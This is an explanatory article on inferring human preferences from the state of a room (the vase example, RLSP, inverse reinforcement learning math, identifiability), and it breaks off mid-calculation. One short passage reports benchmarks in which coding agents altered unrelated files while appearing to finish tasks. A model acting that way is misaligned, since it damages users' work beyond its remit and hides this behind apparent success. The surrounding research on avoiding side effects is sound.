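# Inferring preferences from the state of the world left by past human action

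## What a state of the world can say about the people who shaped it

Inferring preferences from the state of the world means estimating what people want from how they have left their surroundings, without watching or asking them. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) took up the problem because robots often start work in places that people have already arranged. In their usual example, Alice has crossed a room many times, and a vase that stands in her way is still intact. She now sends a robot to a door across the room without mentioning the vase, and the shortest route goes straight through it.

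A robot that considers only what Alice told it to do will smash a vase in its path, even if it can predict exactly what will happen. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, argued that the robot can find a reason to go around the vase in the state of the room. People who have been acting in a place have already changed it to suit what they want, so its condition is evidence of their preferences.

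If Alice had wanted the vase broken, she would have broken it long ago. If she had not cared either way, she would have kept taking the short way and sooner or later knocked it over. If she wanted the vase whole, she would have walked around it each time, leaving the room as the robot finds it. Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019), in *Learning preferences by looking at the world*, a plain-language account of the work, call this last explanation the only consistent one. That is a little too strong, since a careless Alice may have been lucky. The intact vase makes it more probable that she cared, by an amount that depends on how often she crossed the room and how likely a careless crossing was to break the vase. A vase on a high shelf would survive under almost any preferences, so the robot could learn almost nothing from it.

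The argument depends largely on how much effort it takes to produce a given state. Alice has to take a detour to keep the vase whole, and she would not bother under most of the wishes she might have. Dust settles on the vase whatever she wants, so a dusty vase is no sign that she likes dust, though a spotless vase in a dusty room would suggest that she wants it clean. The inference also depends on physical details, such as whether a carpet keeps footprints. The carpet in the room that Shah and colleagues describe does not, so the room would look the same whether or not Alice liked walking there, and the robot learns almost nothing about that preference. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, describe a carpet that does keep footprints and is still pristine although it offers a way to the goal. They conclude that people must have avoided it on purpose. Both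 conclusions are right for the carpet in question.

People seem to reason like this without any training. *Learning what to do by simulating the past* (Lindner and Shah, 2021) asks the reader to imagine walking into a room that contains an elaborate house of cards. Visitors become careful at once, though they have probably never seen one before and evolution is unlikely to have prepared them for it. They rely on the evident work that somebody put into it. The paper adds that even a visitor who would enjoy knocking the cards down knows that doing so counts as destruction.

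### How this differs from demonstrations, comparisons and instructions

Most methods for learning what people want start from something a person does for the robot's benefit, or at least in its presence. She might demonstrate the task while the robot records each step, choose the better of two robot behaviors, or tell the robot what she wants. Jeon and colleagues treat all of these as choices from a set of options, and the robot infers what she must want for her choice to have been a good one.

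They also distinguish what people communicate on purpose from what they "leak". Someone who lunges for the off switch means only to stop the robot, but the lunge is also evidence that whatever the robot was about to do was bad. The way objects are arranged also leaks information, but about earlier actions. Shoes stand in line by a front door because somebody lined them up, and that person may have left hours before the robot arrived. The arranger is the person or people whose past actions shaped what the observer sees, and the observer never sees the arranger act.

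Part of the appeal is that this method saves people time. According to Lindner and Shah, teaching a simulated cheetah to run forward takes 750 human comparisons. Looking at a room takes up nobody's time, and Alice does not have to know that she is teaching.

The drawback is that the final state leaves out much of what happened. A recording of Alice's walk would show the detour, whereas the room shows only that some walk ended with the vase whole. The robot also has to work out for itself what options Alice had. When a person compares two behaviors, the options are those two, but for a room they include every other condition in which Alice might have left it. Jeon and colleagues warn that when the set of options is unstated, the robot may get it wrong and then misjudge what the person wants.

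### Side effects, and wishes that go without saying

The vase is useful to the robot because Alice's request is incomplete. A side effect is a change an agent causes that its instructions neither required nor ruled out. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) also uses a vase to introduce the problem. A robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase of water in its path. Its designer can add a penalty for knocking over the vase, but not for every possible disruption, such as shorting an electrical socket or damaging a wall. An objective that omits something in effect treats it as unimportant. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) cites a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida that ran over animal feces and continued its cleaning cycle, smearing the mess around the house.

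Software agents have the same trouble. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a test of coding agents, found that they modified unrelated files in up to 21.5% of file-management cases while appearing to complete their tasks. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) calls this kind of failure "harmful success" and notes that users may miss the damage because the finished task reassures them.

People leave some wishes out of their requests because those wishes are already met. Shah and Krasheninnikov ask readers what could go wrong if a robot waiter earns one unit of reward for every dish it serves. Their list, which they call incomplete, includes dirt and oil on the furniture, a toppled cabinet of wine bottles, and a robot that keeps serving dishes through a power cut. These problems are easy to forget because the furniture is already clean and the bottles are upright. For the same reason, a robot may be able to infer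 the unstated wishes by observing the room. Shah (2020), in *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, a doctoral dissertation at Berkeley, analyzes the problem formally and finds this evidence particularly well suited to working out what a robot should leave alone.

A cruder remedy is to have the robot change as little as possible. According to *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), most approaches at the time measured side effects against what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. Shah and Krasheninnikov object that such a measure also penalizes changes people want. If Alice asks for coffee, the robot might buy a cup rather than make one, to avoid affecting the water and the coffee maker. They argue that doing nothing is often a sensible default because people have already improved the room, and that a robot that can estimate what those people wanted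 can also tell which changes would spoil it.

The state of the world can show what people want done as well as what they want avoided. A basket of apples near an apple tree suggests that somebody wants apples picked, since someone must have put them in the basket. But the inferred preferences strongly favor keeping things as they are, because the observer assumes that people have already improved the place. Shah calls this a "status quo bias". A robot that acted on these preferences alone would have little reason to change anything. The dissertation therefore treats what the robot learns from its surroundings as a starting belief, which the robot revises as it interacts with Alice.

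### The terms, applied to the vase

Turning the story into a calculation requires a few terms. A *state* is a full description of the surroundings at one moment, including where Alice is standing and whether the vase is whole. The *observed state*, s_0, is the state when the observer first sees the surroundings. An *action* is what an agent does in one time step, such as stepping to the left. The *dynamics* are the rule for how the world changes, given its state and the action taken. In Alice's room, walking into the vase breaks it, and a broken vase is very hard to put back together. The second fact, which Shah stressed in an interview on the podcast TalkRL, matters because an intact vase would be no evidence of care if broken vases repaired themselves.

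A *reward function* gives each state a number that measures how much someone wants it. The number depends on *features*, which are properties of the state such as the number of broken vases or whether someone is standing on the carpet. Shah and colleagues multiply each feature by a weight and add the results, so learning what Alice wants means learning the weights. If she cares about the vase, the weight on broken vases is negative.

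People do not always do what is best by their own standards, so the usual model assumes Alice is *Boltzmann-rational*, meaning she chooses better actions more often, with probability proportional to the exponential of their value.

P(action) ∝ exp(β × value of the action)

The value of an action is the total reward she can expect if she takes it, and β sets how reliably she picks the action with the highest value. At β = 0 she moves at random, and when β is large she picks the best action almost every time. If the detour is short and she cares a lot about the vase, she nearly always walks around it. If two routes are about equally good, she is about equally likely to take either.

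Ordinary reinforcement learning takes a reward function and searches for behavior that scores well on it. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) infers a reward function from behavior. Its standard form needs a record of the states the demonstrator passed through and the actions she took. In the vase problem, the observer has only s_0, so it must consider every walk that could have ended in that state. It must also assume a *horizon*, written T, which is the number of time steps for which the arranger, here Alice, acted before the observed state. The horizon matters because an intact vase is much stronger evidence that Alice cares about it after years of crossings than after one.

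Bayes's rule then combines a prior and a likelihood into a posterior. The *prior* is the probability the observer assigns to each reward function before looking at the room. The *likelihood* is the probability that the room would have ended up as it is if Alice had that reward function. The *posterior* is the probability the observer assigns to each reward function after looking.

P(reward | s_0) ∝ P(s_0 | reward) × P(reward)

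A vase in a busy path is likely to be intact if Alice cares about it and unlikely to be if she does not, so finding it intact raises the posterior probability that she cares. The carpet keeps no footprints, so its state is equally likely whether or not she cares about it, and the posterior equals the prior.

### Where the idea came from

Amodei and colleagues had already expected side effects to be bad on average, because they disturb a status quo that "may reflect human preferences". They suggested giving agents a prior that random changes are more likely to do harm than good, which would make agents cautious about change in general. Shah and colleagues proposed inferring from the observed state which specific changes would do harm.

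They name two older, related problems. One is the frame problem, which dates from 1969 and concerns how to describe in logic what an action does *not* change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates it with an object that someone paints blue and then moves to the garden. A program given only the facts that painting changes color and moving changes position cannot deduce that the object is still blue. It also needs a statement that moving does not change color, and with M actions and N properties it needs almost M × N such statements. Reward functions have a similar gap, since they tend to specify the task and omit everything that should stay unchanged.

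Logicians more or less solved the frame problem with versions of a default rule, which is to assume that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence otherwise. This rule does not work well for inferring preferences. Most actions do leave most things unchanged, but people want some things to change, and the rule cannot distinguish a vase they want left intact from dirty dishes they want washed.

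The second related problem is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) when the observer has only a summary of someone's behavior, which Kangasrääsiö and Kaski (2017) study in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Summary Data*. In their example, a different Alice can travel to work by several routes through different scenery, and the observer tries to infer what scenery she likes from only the length of time her commute took. Their exact method adds up the probabilities of all the routes that could have produced the summary. They used faster approximations of this method to fit a model of human behavior to only a user's task completion times. The vase problem can be seen as a case of IRL from summary data in which the summary is the final state.

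In 2019, Shah and colleagues introduced the observed state as a source of evidence in its own right, along with an algorithm for using it, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP). Lindner and Shah describe the 2021 version, Deep RLSP, which uses neural networks to simulate backwards in time.

In the TalkRL interview, Shah imagined an AI system that knows physics but nothing about people. It comes to Earth and finds box-shaped structures with glass panes at regular intervals, many of them lit at night, and liquids in glasses that a nudge would tip over. A random configuration of atoms would not look like that. Shah then has the system take a hint that somebody was optimizing the world and work out what they were optimizing for.

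That is hard even with the hint. The host, Robin Chauhan, objected that the world also contains hunger, traffic accidents and dirty dishes, which no one wants a robot to reproduce. Shah replied that a system that saw enough of the world would also see the trucks and cargo ships that carry food to people, and would conclude that humans care about having food. It might also conclude that Western countries care only a little about hunger elsewhere, which Shah thought was in some sense accurate, given what those countries do.

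The hint also assumes away the difficulty of knowing who produced the state. Alice's vase may be whole because she took care, or because a caretaker put a new one there last night. Shah and colleagues concede that without known dynamics it is hard to tell whether humans produced a given feature of s_0. An observer in a real room gets no hint, so it must work out who or what the arranger was as well as what the arranger wanted.

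## Theory: inferring a reward from one observed state

Suppose for now that the observer knows that only Alice acted in the room, that she acted for T time steps, and how the room responds to her actions. Suppose it also has a list of features that her reward might depend on. It can then infer her reward by calculation.

Shah and Krasheninnikov start from an algorithm that would take far too long to run. For every reward function Alice might have, the robot would simulate everything she might do and keep the function if the room could end up in its observed state. RLSP replaces this yes-or-no test with a probability and searches for the reward function that makes the observed state most probable.

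### How Alice acts if she has a given reward

The reward in state s is θ · f(s), where f(s) gives the feature values in s and θ gives their weights. Shah and colleagues take their model of Alice from maximum causal entropy IRL, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2010. In *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Gleave and Toyer (2022) call it the most popular formulation of IRL.

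The model needs a value for every action at every time step. It computes these values backward, starting at the observed state and treating everything after that moment as worth zero. At each step,

Q_t(s, a) = θ · f(s) + average of V_{t+1}(s′) over the states s′ that a may lead to

V_t(s) = ln Σ_a exp Q_t(s, a)

π_t(a | s) = exp(Q_t(s, a) − V_t(s))

Here Q_t is the value of taking action a in state s, V_t is the value of being in s, and π_t is Alice's policy, the probability that she takes a in s. This procedure is called soft value iteration. Ordinary value iteration would set V_t to the largest Q_t, but the logarithm in the second line gives a slightly larger number. If Alice has two actions, worth 5 and 2, V_t is about 5.05 and she takes the better one 95% of the time. If both are worth 5, V_t is about 5.69 and she picks each with equal probability.

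Gleave and Toyer derive the same policy differently, as the most random policy that produces the same average feature counts as the demonstrator's behavior. An observer who adopts it therefore assumes as little as possible about Alice beyond those counts.

The formulas omit β, the number that sets how reliably Alice picks the best action. Doubling β has the same effect on her behavior as doubling every weight, so no amount of observation can distinguish stronger preferences from more reliable choices. RLSP in effect sets β to 1, so the size of the weights reflects both.

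### Adding up every past that ends in the observed state

A trajectory, τ, is a complete past sequence of states and actions, from a starting state s_{-T} to s_0. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of the starting state, each action, and each state transition.

p(τ | θ) = p(s_{-T}) × Π_t [π_t(a_t | s_t) × P(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t)]

The first factor is the probability that Alice started in the first state of this past. Each time step then contributes the probability that she chose the action she did and the probability that the room changed as it did. Only the probabilities of her choices depend on θ.

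Gleave and Toyer show that if each action has only one possible result and the starting state is known, the product reduces to exp(total reward along τ) divided by a constant. They warn against using this shortcut when outcomes are random, because it makes the demonstrator seem risk-seeking. Suppose Alice can squeeze past the vase, with an even chance of knocking it over. The shortcut would give a high probability to pasts in which she squeezed by without knocking it over, as though she could choose the outcome as well as the route. In the full formula, she chooses her route before she knows whether the vase will fall.

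The observer has not seen τ. It has seen only s_0, so it adds up the probabilities of all the pasts that end there.

p(s_0 | θ) = Σ p(τ | θ), over every τ that ends in s_0

This is the likelihood in Bayes's rule, and the observer can compute it without deciding which walk Alice took. The more general formula of Kangasrääsiö and Kaski also multiplies each path's probability by the probability that the path would have produced the summary. For RLSP, that second probability is 1 if the path ends in s_0 and 0 otherwise.

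They also give a way to estimate such a sum without working through every path, by simulating many paths and counting how many match the summary. This is hard for a whole room, because few, if any, simulated Alices will leave every cup exactly where the real one did. They propose accepting near matches, which means somebody has to decide how close a match must be.

### The vase in numbers

A small example shows how much evidence an intact vase provides. On each trip across the room, Alice picks one of two equally long routes, one of which goes through the vase. If breaking the vase lowers her reward by c, she avoids it with probability 1/(1 + e^−c). The observer starts out thinking it equally likely that she does not care about the vase (c = 0) and that she cares a good deal (c = 3). She would avoid it half the time if she does not care, and about 95% of the time if she does.

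| Trips with the vase still intact | Probability if c = 0 | Probability if c = 3 | Posterior probability that c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.62 | 0.998 |

An intact vase after one trip raises the observer's probability that Alice is careful only from 0.50 to 0.66, because a careless Alice had an even chance of missing the vase anyway. After five trips, a careless Alice would have needed a lot of luck to miss it every time.

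These numbers depend heavily on how much effort each route takes. If the safe route is longer and adds a penalty of 1 per trip, a careless Alice usually takes the short route through the vase. Finding the vase intact after one trip raises the probability that she cares about it to 0.77, and finding it intact after five raises it to 0.997. If the route through the vase is the longer one and adds a penalty of 3, Alice has little reason to take it whether or not she cares about the vase. The probability is then 0.51 after one trip and only 0.56 after five.

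A broken vase is also evidence, but unlike an intact one, it becomes weaker evidence as the number of trips grows. Finding the vase broken lowers the probability that Alice cares to 0.09 after one trip, but only to 0.18 after five, because even a careful person has had five chances to break it by accident.

The table treats each trip as a separate choice, whereas RLSP has Alice plan ahead. Suppose she loses 3 for each state in which the vase is broken, counting one state after each trip. Since the vase stays broken, an accident on the first of five trips loses her 15, and one on the last loses her 3. She therefore almost always takes the safe route at first, and her probability of taking it falls to the old 0.95 only on the final trip. The vase survives all five trips 95% of the time, instead of 78%. The posterior rises only from 0.96 to 0.97, because it depends mainly on how unlikely a careless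 Alice is to get through five trips without breaking the vase.

Alice's laxness on the last trip is an artifact of setting the value of everything after s_0 to zero, as if her life in the room ended when the robot arrived. The same assumption could mislead a robot that arrives the day before she moves house. It would find the living room full of packed boxes and conclude that she likes boxes, because its model doesn't include the move that follows.

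### What a carpet can record

Walking on the carpet in the same room leaves no footprints, so the observed state s_0 has probability 1 whether or not Alice minds walking there. An observer who starts with a probability of 0.50 that she minds still assigns 0.50 after five hundred trips.

Suppose Alice again has two equally long routes, one of them over a carpet, and every crossing leaves a visible mark. If she either dislikes walking on the carpet by 3 or does not mind, a pristine carpet is the same evidence as an intact vase, and the posterior that she dislikes it is 0.66 after one trip and 0.96 after five. A carpet that wears slowly gives weaker evidence. If a crossing leaves a mark only one time in ten, the posterior is 0.56 when the carpet is still pristine after five trips, and it takes about fifty such trips to reach 0.91. This is the arithmetic behind the untrodden carpet that Jeon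 and colleagues describe.

A carpet that shows each separate crossing can be better evidence than a vase. Suppose Alice has made five trips and slipped once. The broken vase shows only that she hit it at least once, so the probability that she cares about it falls to 0.18. The carpet shows a single track, so the observer can infer that she went around it on the other four trips. That pattern is slightly more likely if she dislikes the carpet, so the probability that she does rises to 0.56.

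The result for the unmarked carpet holds only if nothing else in s_0 depends on Alice's route. If the carpet covers the only way to the door where she is standing, her position is evidence that she was willing to cross it.

### Finding the best weights

The observer can compare two candidate values of c directly, but with a dozen features and any number allowed as a weight, it has to search. RLSP uses gradient ascent. It starts from some θ, works out which small change in the weights would raise ln p(s_0 | θ) fastest, makes that change and repeats.

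The derivative of a logarithm is the derivative of the thing divided by the thing itself. Applying that rule once to p(s_0 | θ) and once to each p(τ | θ) gives

∇ ln p(s_0 | θ) = Σ p(τ | s_0, θ) × ∇ ln p(τ | θ), over every τ that ends in s_0

The last factor is the ordinary IRL gradient, the change in weights that would best explain τ if the observer had watched it happen. RLSP averages that gradient over the possible pasts, counting each in proportion to its probability given the observed state and the current weights.

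Those probabilities depend on the current weights, so RLSP recalculates them for the whole set of pasts after every change to the weights. Suppose the observer finds the vase broken after two trips. If the weights give Alice no penalty for a broken vase, the probability that she broke it on the first trip is two thirds. If she loses 3 in every state with a broken vase, the probability drops to 9%, because a careful planner who breaks the vase most likely does so late.

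For a single past, the gradient is a sum with one term per time step.

g(s_t, a_t) = f(s_t) + average of F_{t+1}(s′) − F_t(s_t)

F_t(s) is the expected total of each feature from state s until the end if Alice acts on the current weights. The first two parts give the expected totals after she chooses a_t, and the last gives them before she chooses. In the vase example with one trip and a weight of zero, the expected number of broken vases is 0.5 before she chooses and 0 after she takes the safe route. The difference is −0.5, so RLSP makes the weight on broken vases more negative.

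The average in the middle of the formula corrects for luck by including all the states an action might have led to, even those that did not occur. The usual IRL gradient counts features in the states the demonstrator actually reached, which works well with many demonstrations because good and bad luck even out. An observer with only one state cannot rely on that, so Shah and colleagues derived the exact gradient.

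With five possible actions at each of 20 time steps, Alice has about 95 trillion possible action sequences, too many to evaluate one at a time. Dynamic programming instead computes one result for each state at each time step and reuses it for every past that passes through that state then. A backward pass produces Alice's policy and the expected feature totals.

F_t(s) = f(s) + average of F_{t+1}(s′) over her actions and their results, with F_0(s) = f(s)

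A forward pass then tracks each state's probability and a running total, G, of the gradient terms for all the pasts that reach that state.

p(s_{t+1}) = Σ π_t(a_t | s_t) P(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t) p(s_t)

G_{t+1}(s_{t+1}) = Σ π_t(a_t | s_t) P(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t) [p(s_t) g(s_t, a_t) + G_t(s_t)]

Both sums run over every state and action that could come just before s_{t+1}. G starts at zero, and p starts as the observer's belief about the starting state. At the end, the gradient is G_0(s_0) divided by p(s_0). In a room with 100 states, a pass covers 10,000 combinations of state, action and time step instead of 95 trillion sequences. The method still requires listing the states, which is impossible for a real room. Lindner and Shah replaced the exact sums with neural networks that simulate backward from s_0.

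They also describe the gradient as moving the weights toward "what the human must have done" and away from what she would do if the current weights were right. When the two agree, the gradient is zero and the search stops.

### The prior, and a version that keeps the uncertainty

In the vase example they never quite agree, because increasing c always makes an intact vase slightly more probable. The best-fitting value of c is therefore infinite, which is an absurd conclusion to draw from one trip across a room.

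Shah and colleagues prevent this with a Gaussian prior, a bell curve centered on zero, for each weight. The prior adds one term to the gradient, −θ/σ², where σ is the width of the curve. This term pulls each weight toward zero in proportion to its size. RLSP then returns the maximum a posteriori estimate, which is the most probable set of weights given both the state and the prior.

With separate trips and σ = 1, the estimated penalty for breaking the vase is 0.40 after one intact trip, 1.18 after five and 2.82 after fifty. Widening the prior to σ = 3 raises the one-trip estimate to 1.56. The intact vase determines the sign of the weight, but after so few trips the weight's size depends a good deal on the choice of σ. This matters when a robot has to weigh the vase against a task, because the task's reward has its own scale.

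A single estimate also doesn't show how unsure the observer should be. After five intact trips with σ = 1, the most probable cost is 1.18, but a cost of zero is still about a quarter as probable. Shah and colleagues describe a second algorithm that samples from the full posterior using Markov chain Monte Carlo, a standard technique. It draws weights at random from the prior, computes p(s_0 | θ) × p(θ), and then proposes a small random change to the weights. If the change raises the product, the algorithm accepts it. Otherwise, the probability of accepting it is the new product divided by the old one. Over many rounds, the weights it passes through form a sample from the posterior.

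Each proposal requires another run of soft value iteration. In early experiments this version was slower and noisier than gradient ascent, so Shah and colleagues did not test it further. They suggest, though, that a robot with the full posterior could act cautiously where it is uncertain, or find the features it knows least about and ask Alice about them.

### Why the reward needs features

More than one reward function can explain even a complete recording of someone's behavior. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a 2004 result by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng that matching an expert's feature counts is enough to imitate the expert but not to identify the expert's reward weights. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) notes that even a reward of zero everywhere can explain the same behavior.

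The zero reward is not much of a problem for RLSP, because it fits any behavior only if the demonstrator is perfectly rational, in which case every route is optimal. A Boltzmann-rational Alice with zero reward picks her routes at random, and she would leave the vase intact through five trips only 3% of the time.

Inferring a reward from a single state can lead to overfitting. If the observer drops the features and allows any function from states to numbers, it can pick the one that gives 1 to s_0 and 0 to every other state. Multiplied by a large enough number, this reward would have Alice steer toward exactly this arrangement of the room, and it explains the observed state about as well as any reward could. Lindner and Shah expect that a neural network trained on the RLSP gradient, free to construct its own features, would learn a similar reward, because one state does not contain enough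 information to show which features matter.

Such a reward is useless to a robot. It gives 0 both to a room where someone has moved a cup by an inch and to a room where the vase is in pieces. It treats the dust and the spot where Alice happens to be standing as goals just as important as the vase. In a different room, where no state is identical to s_0, it gives every state 0.

Features rule it out by forcing similar states to have similar rewards. A room with 20 yes-or-no properties has 1,048,576 states, and an unrestricted reward has a separate number for each, while a linear reward has only 20 weights. A linear reward that favors the intact vase must also favor intact vases wherever they stand and whatever the room's other properties are, so a robot can apply that preference in new situations.

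The list of features, fixed before the observer looks at the room, therefore limits which preferences it can infer. If the list has no feature for broken vases, no number of trips will produce a weight on them. A less obvious problem arises when features always change together. Suppose the vase is full of water, so that in every past Alice might have lived through, a broken vase comes with a wet floor. The observer cannot tell from the state which of the two she wanted to avoid, and a Gaussian prior of equal width on both splits the weight evenly between them. If she cared only about the vase, the robot would penalize breaking an empty one half as much as it should, and would also penalize mopping because it wets the floor. Lindner and Shah learn the features separately, from other data about the environment, and use the single state only to set the weights.

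### The observed state as a choice

When Jeon and colleagues treat the condition of a room as a choice among the conditions in which Alice might have left it, they need a rule that translates each option into behavior with a reward. They call this rule the grounding function. A state has no reward of its own in their scheme, so the grounding function replaces it with all the histories that could have led to it, each counted equally. The probability of a state is then

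P(s | r) ∝ exp(β × average reward of the histories that end in s)

RLSP instead adds up the probabilities of those histories. Jeon and colleagues call the two formulas "almost the same" and note that they would coincide if the Boltzmann distribution were replaced with a linear one. For the vase, the difference is large. With one trip, each state has one history behind it, and both formulas give 0.66. With five trips, one sequence of choices leaves the vase intact and 31 leave it broken. RLSP counts all of these sequences, so a careless Alice has only a 3% chance of leaving the vase intact. The other formula treats intact and broken as two equally good options for a careless Alice, so her chance of leaving it intact is 50% however many trips she makes. The posterior probability that she cares therefore cannot exceed two thirds.

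The choice formula leaves out how easily each state comes about by accident, which provides most of the evidence in the vase example. But it puts very different kinds of evidence into one form. If Alice has left the room in a certain state, demonstrated a task and once switched the robot off, the robot can multiply the three likelihoods and update on all the evidence at once. It can also use RLSP's likelihood for the room and the choice formula for the demonstration and the shutdown.

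Researchers still use the framework, mostly for deliberate feedback. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) models six kinds with it, including ratings, corrections and demonstrations, but none of the six is a state left behind by past action. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) applies it to demonstrations and emergency stops, among others, and uses the fact that, as β grows without limit, each choice implies only that the chosen option is worth at least as much as the alternatives. In that limit, the intact vase implies only that breaking it is no improvement. Any estimate of how much Alice minds depends entirely on the assumption that she sometimes makes mistakes.

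The observer still has to guess which options Alice had. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) define the options for an observed state as the states a person could have reached in T time steps. They studied what happens when a robot gets the options wrong, using simulated demonstrations because these are simpler to analyze. In most of their random trials, the mistake did not change the robot's later behavior. In some it did great damage, and in the worst kind of case the robot inferred nearly the opposite of the truth. In one simulation, the person considered only paths that ended at a goal, though the best path avoided the lava by never going to the goal. The robot assumed that she had considered and rejected that path, so its estimate of what she wanted was badly wrong.

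The same error is easy to make when inferring a reward from an observed state. Suppose a locked gate blocked the route through the vase on all five of Alice's trips. She had no choice, so the intact vase is no evidence of what she wants. An observer who believes the gate was open will still conclude, with 96% confidence, that she cares about the vase.

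## Theory: telling the person apart from the environment

The locked gate is an example of a general problem. A person and her environment together produce the state of a room, so an observer who sees only the room has difficulty telling what each contributed.

### One result, many explanations

Suppose the room is in state s. The probability that it is in state s′ one time step later is

P(s′ | s) = Σ_a π(a | s) × P(s′ | s, a)

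For each action a, the formula multiplies the probability that Alice takes it by the probability that it leads to s′. It then adds these products over all actions, so the result doesn't show which action she took. A change in the dynamics can offset a change in Alice's behavior and leave the sum the same. If two explanations agree on this sum for every pair of states, and on how the room started, they give s_0 the same probability, however many time steps came before it.

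Suppose each vase in Alice's house is dusty with probability 0.953. One explanation is that dust settles on a vase with that probability, and Alice neither affects the dust nor cares about it. Another is that vases stay clean unless somebody dirties them, and Alice prefers dusty vases by 3 units. A Boltzmann-rational Alice with that preference dirties a vase with probability 1/(1 + e^−3), which is also 0.953.

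An observer who starts out thinking these explanations equally likely will still think so after seeing a thousand vases. Each dusty vase multiplies both probabilities by 0.953 and each clean one multiplies both by 0.047, so their ratio never changes. The idea that Alice dirties her own vases seems absurd to people only because they already know about dust.

Intermediate explanations are also possible. Suppose an untouched vase becomes dusty with probability d, and Alice can either leave it alone or ensure that it becomes dusty. For each value of d below, only one strength of preference brings the total to 0.953.

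| Probability d that an untouched vase becomes dusty | Share of vases Alice dirties | Her preference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | Likes dust by 3.0 |
| 0.50 | 0.91 | Likes dust by 4.5 |
| 0.90 | 0.53 | Likes dust by 1.0 |
| 0.92 | 0.41 | Dislikes dust by 4.7 |

When d is high, Alice's actions barely change how much dust there is, so even a strong preference has only a small effect on what she does. A small error about how often untouched vases get dusty can therefore reverse an observer's conclusion about her preference. An observer who thinks that 90% of them get dusty will conclude that she mildly likes dust, while one who thinks 92% do will conclude that she strongly dislikes it.

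A complete film of the vases would not help if it left out Alice's actions, because the probability of the whole film is a product of the same sums. *Latent Actions from Factorized Transition Effects under Agent Ambiguity* (2026) makes this point about machines that try to learn actions from video. It compares the problem to f(u) = u², where an output of 1 could have come from an input of 1 or −1. Similarly, different combinations of an action and an outside cause could have produced the same visible change.

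The ambiguity is harmless if the only goal is prediction. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* describes a hypothetical rival to general relativity that makes exactly the same predictions. No data could change the relative probability of the two theories, but a physicist could use either one. The essay contrasts this with preferences. In the case of Alice's dusty vases, both explanations predict the next vase in her house equally well, but a robot has to decide whether to wipe it, and the right choice depends on which explanation is true.

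### The assumptions that settle the question

RLSP can infer Alice's reward weights because its designers fix everything else that determines this sum in advance. Shah and colleagues call the assumptions of known dynamics and hand-coded features unrealistic, but argue that an observer who has only s_0 needs them. Each assumption also implies something about who or what arranged the state the observer sees.

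| Assumption | What it implies about whose arrangement this is | What goes wrong if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Known action set | Alice could have produced other states and passed them over | The observer mistakes what she could not do for what she did not want |
| Known dynamics | Whatever happens regardless of her actions is the environment's doing | A natural process looks like her work, or her work looks natural |
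| Fixed list of features | She arranged the room only for the sake of properties on the list | A wish with no feature disappears, or attaches itself to a listed property that changes with it |
| Start-state distribution | Whatever was already there is not her doing | The observer credits her with a previous tenant's choices |
| Known horizon | She was there, making choices, for exactly T time steps | The observer misjudges how many chances she had to change things |
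| Single agent | Every choice that shaped the room was hers | She gets the credit or the blame for other people and for the cat |
| Boltzmann-rationality | What she did often is what she wanted | Habits and regular mistakes look like wishes |

The inferred preferences depend as much on the actions available to Alice in the model as on the dynamics. Suppose dust settles on every vase and, in the model, Alice can wipe it off. If 95.3% of the vases are dusty anyway, the inferred reward for leaving the dust is 3 units higher than for wiping it. Unless one of the features records whether she is wiping, RLSP has to attribute her reluctance to clean to a liking for dust. The same error occurs if the vases are actually on a shelf she cannot reach.

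The start-state distribution describes what the observer believes the room was like before Alice could change it, so it affects how much of the room's current state the observer attributes to her. Suppose her living room wall is yellow, repainting it would take 3 units of effort, and she had one chance to do so. The observer thinks it equally likely that she prefers yellow to white by 3 units and that she doesn't care. If the observer knows the wall was white when she moved in, she must have painted it, and the probability that she prefers yellow rises to 0.91. If the wall was already yellow, the probability is only 0.51, because an indifferent Alice would probably have left it alone too. If the observer considers both starting colors equally likely, the probability is 0.60.

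Treating every starting state as equally likely, one of the two options that Shah and colleagues tried, is a strong assumption for some objects. A deck of 52 cards has about 8 × 10^67 possible orders. If an observer assumes the deck started in a random order and then finds it in perfect order, it will be nearly certain that somebody sorted the cards, even though new decks come from the factory in that order.

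Assuming too long a horizon can make a preference look stronger or weaker, depending on the kind of preference. If Alice crossed the room once but an observer assumes she crossed it five times, the observer will put the probability that she cares about the vase at 0.96 instead of 0.66. With the basket of apples, the same mistake makes her look less interested. Suppose the basket holds two apples and Alice could pick one or none at each time step. If she had two time steps, she picked an apple every time she could. An observer who assumes four steps will infer that she is indifferent, since an indifferent person would pick two on average. For an observer who assumes a hundred steps, the best fit is that she dislikes picking apples by 3.9 units.

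The assumption of a single agent hides a second person inside the dynamics. If Bob also lives in the house, the effect of Alice's action depends on what he does:

P(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π_Bob(b | s) × P(s′ | s, a, b)

This has the same form as the sum for Alice. To an observer studying Alice, Bob is part of the environment, like the dust, and the observer needs to know his habits to infer her preferences. If Bob wipes the vases every morning and the observer leaves him out of its model, it will conclude that Alice likes them clean. What counts as the environment therefore depends on whose preferences the observer is inferring, and someone has to choose that before running the algorithm.

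### If nobody used the room

Behind most of these assumptions lies a more basic one, that someone was there at all. In the vase example, five trips past an intact vase raised the probability that Alice cares about it from 0.50 to 0.96. Now suppose that there is only a 0.5 chance that anyone used the room. If nobody did, the vase is certain to be intact, whatever Alice wants. The probability of finding it intact is then

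If she cares: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.78 = 0.89

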